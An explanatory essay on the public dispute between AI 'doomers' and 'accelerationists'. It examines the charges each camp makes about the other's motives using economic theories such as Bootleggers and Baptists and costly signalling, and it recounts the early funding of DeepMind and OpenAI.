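# AI "Doomers" and "Accelerationists": What the Evidence Says About Each Camp's Motives and Incentives

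## The two camps and what they accuse each other of

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" are the common names for two sides in a public dispute over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence, and whether they should build its most powerful forms at all. A doomer thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. The dispute is partly technical and economic, but much of it concerns honesty. Each camp accuses the other of believing, or pretending to believe, whatever suits its interests. Since "doomer" is often an insult, the neutral term for people who work or campaign to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, inside or outside companies, is "safety advocates".

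### What each camp believes

Doomers worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what they have made. Alignment is the problem of making such a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Doomers told the NPR reporter Kaste (2025) that machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder. They argue that if developers build a superintelligence before they solve alignment, it may pursue something people do not want, and people will not be clever enough to stop it. Nate Soares, who appears in Kaste's report, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

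eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, lists among the doomers the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned of extinction for two decades; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their demands vary widely. In 2023 Tegmark's institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, while Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and the work had to stop. The same year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that asked for much less, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that the signatories included Hinton and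 Bengio but also Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run three of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

Accelerationists argue that if AI will speed up medicine and science, each year of delay means deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. Prospect described the camp as believing that people owe faster progress to future generations, a point the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen pressed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Justen discloses at the top of his guide that he works at a journalism centre supported by a large funder of AI safety. He lists two other accelerationist worries: governments could use AI regulation to gain Orwellian powers, and established companies could use the language of safety to shut out start-ups and developers who give their models away.

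Besides Andreessen, eNCA's list of accelerationists includes David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar"; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yann LeCun is on the list too, mostly because he has spent years calling the warnings of Hinton and Bengio overblown. The three men shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

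Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose founders reached a stranger version of this view through physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up free energy. On this account, life is one result of that tendency, and evolution, intelligence and capitalism are later ones, each better at finding and using energy. Beff also argues that regulators cannot steer such a complicated system because their models of it are too simple, and that their attempts suppress the variety on which adaptation depends. Beff concludes that people should let markets discover what a new technology is good for and help the whole process along, even if intelligence ends up leaving biology behind. A reader's reply under the notes objects that a doctor could use the same reasoning to refuse to treat a woman's cancer, on the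 ground that the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. What nature tends to do doesn't determine what people ought to want. The wider camp's position depends little on this argument, however. Andreessen and Tan spread what Justen calls watered-down versions of the philosophy, and someone can reject Beff's physics entirely and still think it a mistake to regulate AI.

### Where the labels came from

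The founders of e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism," chose the name themselves. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet from the account Beff Jezos, which *Forbes* later linked to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. "Accelerationism" was already the name of an older body of thought, associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, about capitalism and technology remaking society. "Effective" mocked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Its leading thinkers had come to rank rogue AI as the gravest threat of the century. "We decided to troll them a bit," Beff explains in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation. Justen says fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024. Andreessen's manifesto has "techno-optimist" in its title, though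 Fortune (2023) put him firmly in the accelerationist camp.

The label "doomer" came from outside the group, and most people given it dislike it. They object that it turns an estimate, which should be open to new evidence, into membership of a tribe. The term is also vague. Some speakers reserve it for people whose p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is above 80 per cent, while others apply it to anyone who takes the possibility seriously. Yudkowsky has tried "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a substitute, without much success. Critics answer, with some justice, that if the group will not settle on a name, others will choose one. The psychologist Steven Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). On the other side, e/acc supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

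### Why two camps are too few

Many critics distrust both sides. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, sorts the experts into doomers, boosters and "realists", who worry most about what powerful humans will do with AI. It argues that any two groups can unite against the third. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing very quickly and that realists refuse to see it. The essay's example is the 2023 Munk Debate, in which Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. Their opponents, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, disagreed with them for very different reasons. LeCun thought the technical problems solvable and the benefits vast,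 while Mitchell doubted that AI could become so powerful in the near term and wanted attention paid to job losses and disinformation.

The best-known critics of present harms include Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They focus on racial bias in policing software, surveillance, and the low-paid contractors who do traumatic work for AI companies. Some of them think doomers and accelerationists resemble each other more than either would like. *Humanity's Gambit*, an essay sympathetic to the doomers, reports the argument in the book *The AI Con* that both camps treat AI as godlike and disagree only about whether it will be kind.

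Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject the picture of AI as godlike for different reasons. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not as a separate species. They present this view as a description of AI as of April 2025, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and a reader can accept one of the three without the others. The essay became a standard point of reference, but, as Justen notes, nobody holds conferences or lobbies officials on its behalf, which may be why journalists so often leave the position out when they describe the debate.

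Lab leaders are the hardest people to place in either camp. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all signed a warning about extinction from AI while building it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay summed up their position as "AI is risky, but if we get it right it will save us all", and thought it the hardest position for the public to take at face value. Journalists classify these leaders and their companies differently. eNCA puts Amodei among the doomers. Vox reserves that word for people who think extinction is all but certain unless governments or companies radically constrain AI, and places Anthropic somewhere in the middle, with OpenAI, Meta and Google nearer the accelerationists. Individuals also change positions. The LessWrong essay listed the investor Reid Hoffman as a booster in 2023, and two years later he was defending Anthropic against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind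 Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

### The five charges

Five accusations recur in the dispute.

1. Safety advocates speed up the development of dangerous AI by trying to build a safe superintelligence.
2. Safety advocates understate the risk in order to keep their access, meaning a job at a lab, use of its unreleased models or internal data, or a hearing from officials.
3. Safety advocates, or the companies that employ them, overstate the risk to win sales, grants or regulatory capture, which is what happens when rules end up serving the companies that lawmakers meant to restrain.
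4. Talk of extinction distracts the public and lawmakers from the harm that AI does now.
5. Accelerationists dismiss the risk because they profit when other people dismiss it.

Only some of these are charges of bad faith. An essay in Salon (2024) argued that doomers have done more than the accelerationists to bring powerful AI closer, by popularising the idea and then going to work for the leading companies. That could be true even if the doomers were sincere. The distraction charge is also about effects. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, accepts that the doomsayers are serious but fears that their "apocalyptic prognostications" will stifle work on more immediate problems.

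Regulatory capture is the accusation with the most powerful backers. A rich company can absorb the cost of complying with a safety law and a start-up may not be able to, so the rich company ends up with fewer rivals. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might have this in mind, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and Sacks has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the capture charge against Amodei that August. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the next month with a public warning about superintelligence, Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", according to Ough (2026) in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Musk owns a frontier lab, and in 2023 he signed Tegmark's letter asking for a pause. The suspicion is not limited to the right.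 Schneier, who wants tighter control of corporate power, wrote in 2023 that the regulations Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for would probably protect the market position of the leading companies.

Safety advocates face accusations of both overstating and understating the risk. Nobody can do both to the same audience at the same time. But different advocates could each do one, and a single company could in principle exaggerate the danger to lawmakers and play it down to its customers, so proving one charge against one speaker would not refute the other in general.

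The accusations against the accelerationists are mostly about money. eNCA says they "make their fortunes" on the technology's success. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* asks whether accelerationists are intellectually honest, using Andreessen as the test case. When Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon complained that "tech bros" were turning the president's supporters away from him "while they line their pockets".

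The main public events since 2023 are these:

- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes his manifesto.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board, with several doomers on it by Prospect's account, dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- February 2025: Vance tells the Paris AI summit that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future.
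- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Amodei rejects the claim.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns, and dozens of members of Congress call for action.

### Truth, incentive and motive

People who trade these accusations tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the claim about risk is true, whether the speaker has an incentive (something to gain or lose by making the claim), and whether that incentive became a motive, shaping what the speaker said. Outsiders can use accounts, contracts and shareholdings to establish whether there is an incentive, but they can only infer a motive.

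Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Huang's opinion that talk of AI wiping out humanity is nonsense with Amodei's warnings. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, so a slowdown would cost Huang money. That has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, because Nvidia's sales this year would be the same either way. It also doesn't show why Huang holds his opinion. Pinker, who sells no chips, has also argued that AI may not be so dangerous. People can evidently reach that view without Huang's incentive, and Huang may have reached it the same way.

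A speaker's incentives change how much a listener should learn from the mere fact that the speaker holds an opinion. Testimony is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. If Huang would call the fear nonsense whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence, and the same goes for Amodei if he would sound the alarm regardless. But anyone can check their arguments without knowing who pays them. The participants can be touchy about this difference. Alexander accused Pinker of personal attacks, and Pinker replied that he had mainly offered arguments. Alexander (2026) later called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

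Inferring people's motives from their incentives requires other evidence, such as whether they change their message when their interests change, or whether researchers with different employers see the risk differently. Declarations of sincerity help very little. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning by writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He may well have meant it, but a participant in the psy op that Musk suspects could have written the same sentence. A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. Giving up a job at Anthropic comes much closer to that than posting about the danger while keeping the job.

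## What theories of self-interest predict

Theories about motives are testable because someone who warns about AI in order to sell it should behave differently from someone who warns out of fear. Most of the accusations in this dispute draw, knowingly or not, on theories that make such predictions and that economists and sociologists developed for other industries.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best known of these theories comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle joined the US government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators economics, since their rules seemed to cost far more than necessary. He found that many regulators already knew the economics, and that companies did not always oppose the costly rules. Some companies even feared that he would get rid of them. He concluded that industry often wants regulators to protect it from competition,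 and that a carefully written rule can do this while the public believes the rule serves everyone.

The theory's name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the closures on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, and that neither moral arguments nor political spending is enough alone. The Baptists make the moral case in public, while the bootleggers, much less visibly, spend some of their expected profits on politics.

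The Baptists don't have to be dishonest for this arrangement to work. It probably works better if they mean what they say, because the bootleggers also rely on them to make sure officials enforce the rule. So proof that a company would profit from an AI safety law is evidence about the company, not about the campaigners who want the same law.

Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He accepts that the Baptists of AI may be genuine, and even that they may be right, but argues that the bootleggers use them as cover and win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted a law that would break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and afterwards the same banks grew much larger. (That the banks grew does not show that the law made them grow, which is the part his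 argument needs.)

Andreessen then concedes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and turns to the arguments. He argues that AI won't cause extinction because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that something that isn't alive has no goals and so cannot want to kill anyone. This misses what most doomers fear, which is that AI could kill people in the course of pursuing some goal. A system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it plays for checkmate.

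He soon drops this concession. He complains that believers in extinction offer no testable hypothesis, and says he will therefore question their motives. He guesses that some people who build AI dramatise the danger to make their work seem important, that professional safety researchers are doomers for the salary, and that "AI risk" has become a cult of the kind California is famous for.

These guesses are hard to reconcile. A cult member believes what he says and may give up a career for it, and a bootlegger does neither, so the same behaviour cannot be evidence for both. Different people could fit different guesses, but then somebody has to say who fits which. The guess about salaries also fits Yandle's theory poorly, because his bootlegger profits from the restriction itself. A safety researcher draws her salary whether or not Congress passes anything, and might find fewer donors if Congress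 solved the problem. If her grants depend on a danger, she has some reason not to find that the danger is small. But that incentive would lead her to exaggerate the danger, not to favour rules that shut out start-ups.

### How a costly rule can pay

The charge of regulatory capture depends on a safety law hurting a large company's rivals more than it hurts the company itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half and might have to close. If the large company then earned more than $10 million a year in extra profit from the start-up's former customers, the law would be worth lobbying for to the large company, even if the audits were useless.

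Yandle describes a case from the timber industry. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply, but lumber prices soared and its first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent on the year before. The company had meanwhile employed biologists to look for more owl habitat on land it did not own.

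The theory can be tested because bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care mostly about the principle. A bootlegger would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because he wants less competition but just as much consumption. Yandle lists the details that reveal bootleggers' influence: exemptions for existing firms, stricter limits on new plants than on old ones, and rules that require a particular technology instead of a result. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Groups tied to the dirty coal of the eastern United States celebrated along with most environmentalists.

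An AI law that served the leading companies' interests might require licences they already hold, prescribe safety methods only they can afford, or put its heaviest duties on developers who give their models away. A company seeking an advantage from regulation would have little reason to want a law that covered only the most expensive models, since the companies that asked for it would bear nearly all the cost. Such a law could still protect them against a rival about to reach the threshold, however. The labs' positions on particular bills are therefore better evidence of their motives than their remarks about regulation in general.

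Yandle also observed that bootleggers sometimes make the Baptists' moral arguments themselves. When members of Congress from oil-producing areas attacked the subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, the National Corn Growers Association took up global warming and marked Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on the climate. AI companies raise the same difficulty, because the same chief executive can warn about the danger and profit from the warning. The corn growers' timing is suspicious, because they became concerned about the climate just when their subsidy needed defending. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that timing counts in the AI companies' favour, because their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to enrich.

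Alexander's other main argument is that AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried as those with ties. If so, the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still be exploiting it. That would fit Yandle's theory, which requires Baptists who would preach temperance even if bootleggers did not benefit from it.

### Danger as advertising

A company might profit from fear of its product even if no law is passed. People who believe that a product could destroy the world are likely to believe that it could also do office work. This idea is often called "criti-hype", although the term began as a complaint about critics. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the term to Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech. Belshaw found it through the writer Cory Doctorow, who has long mocked the idea that Meta owns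 a "mind-control ray", meaning technology so good at making people buy things that investors should pour money into the company. A critic who warns the public about such technology repeats the company's sales pitch. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast about AI and extinction, admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of criti-hype. Journalists and campaigners can produce it in good faith, and the company benefits without paying them.

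People often accuse the labs of both advertising and regulatory capture, but the two schemes require different behaviour. A company that wants to shut out rivals through regulation needs a law that limits what can be sold, and a company that issues warnings to boost its sales has no use for such a law. The advertising theory also predicts which dangers a company will mention. Customers are attracted to powerful models, but few businesses want to hand their accounts to software that might deceive them. A company that advertises through fear should therefore emphasise how capable its models are, preferably around a product launch or a funding round, and avoid mentioning cases where they lied to users.

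In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween newsletter from The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and well-known teacher of AI, describes how a company can frighten people about AI in general and then offer to save them with its own safe product. Confessing to faults might then be good advertising after all. But if boasts, confessions and reassurances all count as advertising, no statement could be evidence against the theory. The only test left is whether the warnings attract customers or drive them away.

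Ng lists five incentives for raising alarm about AI. People who warn of the danger can cast themselves as saviours. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to interest investors. Alarm is an easy way to get attention. And anyone who sells compliance services gains when lawmakers add requirements; Ng cites what he considers a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law. All of these incentives are possible, and some are surely real. But most of them would reward an honest alarmist as well as a dishonest one, so a reader can't use the list to distinguish the two. Ng more or less acknowledges this, writing that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess" and that he would rather argue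 about what a policy does.

Alexander mentions another version of the corporate plot, in which talk of extinction takes up newspaper space that would otherwise go to plagiarism or water use. This would work only if hearing about extinction made people care less about present harms, and researchers have run experiments to test whether it does.

### Investors and chip makers

Yandle's theory applies equally to people who oppose government regulation of AI. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper written during an earlier wave of deregulation, applies the theory to deregulation. It concludes that the pattern is universal, though the kind of moral argument that succeeds can vary greatly between administrations. Accelerationists have their own Baptists, who believe that each year of delay causes deaths or that AI regulation will end in tyranny. Investors and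 chip makers are the obvious candidates for their bootleggers.

A limit on training would reduce a chip maker's sales, and higher compliance costs would hurt an investor with shares in AI start-ups. Both can protect their interests by saying that the risk is imaginary, which costs them nothing and requires no coordination. Andreessen wrote that people with salaries or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers, meaning advocates who profit from the position they promote. By the same rule, a venture capitalist who fosters calm about his own investments is probably one too. These financial interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

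If self-interest explains investors' opinions about AI risk, those opinions should depend on what they own, and not every investor will dismiss the risk. An investor in a leading lab might welcome a law that would put start-ups out of business, while someone invested in those start-ups should oppose it. A chip maker should dismiss any danger whose remedy is fewer chips, and take more seriously a danger whose remedy is more of them, such as cyberattacks by AI that only other AI can stop.

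Yann LeCun, the one "godfather of AI" who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander remarks in an aside, but he was calling the warnings overblown years before he had it. He worked for Meta during much of that time, so he had incentives then too. Still, anyone who counts Dario Amodei's early warnings in his favour should do the same with LeCun's early scepticism.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

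Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can be perfectly informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A traveller who asks a stranger which platform the London train leaves from has little reason to doubt the answer. Cheap talk is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed. Costly signals, which require a sacrifice, are more informative, but only if the sacrifice is more worthwhile for a sincere speaker than for a pretender. Someone who resigns from a lab over a cause, for example, gives up a salary and gains a hearing for that cause, which a believer values and a pretender doesn't.

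A worked example shows how much difference this makes. Call a speaker sincere if she says what she thinks, and insincere if he says whatever pays. Suppose a listener starts at even odds, so that out of 200 speakers 100 are sincere and 100 are not. A sincere speaker warns about AI with probability 0.6, since not every honest person thinks AI is dangerous and some who do will keep quiet. Write *q* for the probability that an insincere speaker warns. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

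probability that a speaker who warns is sincere = 0.6 / (0.6 + *q*)

If warnings benefit the speaker, *q* might be 0.5. The listener then hears 60 sincere warnings and 50 insincere ones, so the probability that any one of these speakers is sincere is 60/110, or about 55 per cent. The listener has learned almost nothing, because the probability was already 50 per cent. If warnings with the same wording leave the speaker worse off, *q* might fall to 0.1. The listener then hears 60 sincere warnings and 10 insincere ones, and the probability of sincerity rises to 60/70, or about 86 per cent.

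The numbers are invented, but they show where the two camps disagree. People who call the labs cynical assume that the labs gain from issuing warnings, while people who defend the labs assume that they lose by it. Sales figures, share prices and the text of laws can help to settle this without anyone having to know what a chief executive is thinking.

The example overstates how much we learn from warnings that carry a penalty, because the penalty will also deter some sincere people. Suppose it halves the number of sincere speakers who warn, from 60 to 30. A warning is still good evidence of sincerity, at 30/40 or 75 per cent. But 70 sincere people are now silent along with 90 insincere ones, so the probability that a silent speaker is sincere is about 44 per cent, close to the listener's starting estimate. This bears on the accusation that safety advocates understate the risk from AI to keep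 their access. When a person could lose her job for speaking up, her silence is poor evidence of what she believes, and also poor evidence that she is honest.

The same reasoning applies when an executive loses nothing by calling the danger nonsense. A listener would learn much more if he said his own product was too dangerous to sell.

The 86 per cent figure is the probability that the speaker is sincere, not the probability that AI is dangerous. If Andreessen were right that AI risk is a cult, its members would send costly signals all the time, as people do when they give away their houses because they expect the world to end.

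### Honest people with convenient beliefs

The example divides speakers into the sincere and the insincere, but many people are neither. The head of a lab may fear superintelligence and also enjoy how that fear helps the company's reputation. There may be no fact about which motive is the "real" one. It is more useful to look at what he does when the two motives conflict, such as when acting on the fear would mean falling behind a competitor.

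People can also deceive themselves. In motivated reasoning, a person scrutinises unwelcome arguments more than welcome ones, and so comes to sincerely hold a convenient belief. Ng says he has watched people begin with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive some praise or attention, and become more alarmist over time. The wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements then keeps them going. In the same way, an investor whose colleagues applaud a mildly sceptical remark about AI risk could drift just as far in the other direction.

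Academics also have incentives, including funding, to overstate what they know. The economist Charles Manski writes about the "lure" of incredible certitude, the temptation for researchers to express more confidence than their data and assumptions justify. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, most of them academics. They complained that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. They exaggerated benefits because that was what their funders were paying for. Researchers whose funders pay for work on dangers are probably not immune to the same pressure, but Galanos's interviews do not show that they have given in to it.

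Selection can also make employees' opinions match their employer's position. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten is gravely worried about extinction and that a safety charity hires only from that tenth. Everyone it employs will be gravely worried, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that their salaries had shaped their views. A lab that recruits people who expect superintelligence will show much the same pattern, as will a venture capital firm that hires optimists. Comparing employees with everyone else cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of pay, because that requires knowing what the employees thought before they were hired.

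Safety researchers may also understate their fears for reasons other than self-interest. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama", preferring less surprising or less alarming conclusions, because restraint is a norm of their community. A safety researcher who plays down her fears might be protecting her access to a lab, or she might be writing the way scientists write. If she is following the scientific norm, her tone shouldn't change much when she leaves the lab, and scientists with no access to protect should sound just as cautious.

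### The certainty trough

All these theories start from what people want, whereas the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile guidance, started from what they know. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have seen how untidy the work is. It is lowest among people who have committed themselves to the technology but only use what the researchers tell them, such as managers and sponsors; this dip is the trough. It is highest among people who feel alienated from the institutions involved or who back a different technology. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and the ignorant to be afraid.

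The theory predicts that researchers who train AI models will have more doubts about the models' safety than the investors and officials who rely on the researchers' results. Self-interest alone gives no reason to expect this, at least if researchers don't profit from warnings. A researcher with shares in her lab loses as much from a panic as an outside investor with the same shares, so both should be equally reassuring. If the researcher is consistently more worried, her closeness to the work explains it better than her financial interest does.

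But the same researcher should also be less sure than an outside campaigner that superintelligence will kill everyone, because working closely with models has shown her how often confident predictions about them fail. Galanos quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote in 2018 that the strongest belief in AI seemed to come from philosophers, evolutionary biologists and other outsiders, enchanted by their distance from the machines. Collins wrote this before ChatGPT, and before Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both insiders, became two of the best-known people to warn of the danger.

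The trough is only a pattern, and Galanos warns against taking it at face value because not everyone who works in AI produces new knowledge. An engineer who builds an app on another company's model may sit at the bottom of the trough while calling himself an insider. Researchers can also be too attached to their own work. *Truth Machines* (2006), on the climate-science blog Climate Audit, quotes Myanna Lahsen's study of scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Meteorologists who wanted to check the climate models complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality", and Lahsen thought that people further from the models sometimes knew of limitations that the modellers were unwilling to see. If AI labs are similar, researchers' confidence deserves less weight than MacKenzie's curve implies, and knowledgeable outsiders' doubts deserve more.

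### What would count against each charge

The table below lists the five charges in seven rows. The charge that safety advocates overstate the risk has three rows, for sales, regulation and grants, because each rewards different behaviour.

| Charge | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates speed up the race to superintelligence | Their companies and research bring dangerous capabilities sooner than rivals would have managed without them | Rivals reach the same capabilities at about the same time without using their work |
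| Safety advocates understate the risk to keep access | People sound more alarmed in private than in public, and more alarmed after they leave a lab than before | Their message stays the same after they leave, or people with no access to lose are just as restrained |
| Labs overstate the risk to win sales | Warnings cluster around launches and funding rounds, stress power over disobedience, and attract customers | Leaders gave the same warnings before they had a product, or the warnings cost the lab customers |
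| Labs overstate the risk to capture regulation | Labs support licences and exemptions that favour existing companies, and oppose rules that fall mainly on themselves | Labs support rules that spare smaller rivals and cost the labs most |
| Researchers overstate the risk to win grants | A researcher's estimate of the risk rises after she takes safety funding | Her estimate was as high before the funding, and researchers without such funding give similar ones |
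| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | People who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms | Their concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| Accelerationists dismiss the risk because they profit | Investors' and executives' opinions follow their holdings, and change when the holdings change | They held the same opinion before they invested, or keep it after they sell |

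## What safety advocates built: did they speed up the race to superintelligence?

Hardly anyone on either side denies that people who feared advanced AI helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The dispute is over whether these founders and funders brought forward the danger they were warning about. If other companies would have built the same systems at about the same time without them, they changed little except who was in charge.

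### Labs founded on a warning

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few investors cared about AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, already known for warning about such machines, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and used Thiel's love of chess to start the conversation. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) and became DeepMind's first major backers. Yudkowsky had also started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and peril of AGI, with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010, according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

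Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and a year after co-founding DeepMind he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". TIME describes the company's mission as developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems, and notes that Legg has led the team that tries to keep such systems under control. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this. He told Metz and colleagues that the benefits were huge and that the goal was to reduce the downsides, not to pause.

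Two other early investors backed DeepMind because they were afraid of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was sceptical about AI risk until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He joined DeepMind's later funding rounds, ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, and sat on its board. Elon Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology.

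Hassabis had promised his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best protection against misuse. Then Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Hassabis concluded that a small company could no longer compete for researchers. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The founders sold to Google for $650 million. Their choice suggests that they did care about safety, though the conditions gave them less control than they had hoped. Scott Alexander wrote in 2022 that Google had been taking away the lab's autonomy.

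OpenAI began as an answer to DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. That July Musk argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at a birthday party. Musk said that machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. By the end of the year Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI with a group of researchers.

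OpenAI's founders could hardly say they wanted to avoid a race, since they had created a rival to DeepMind. Musk saw it as a contest. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and added that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

OpenAI says Musk gave its nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). One of those donors was Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, lists the grant as $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to do good mainly through its partnership with OpenAI and secondarily through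 the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

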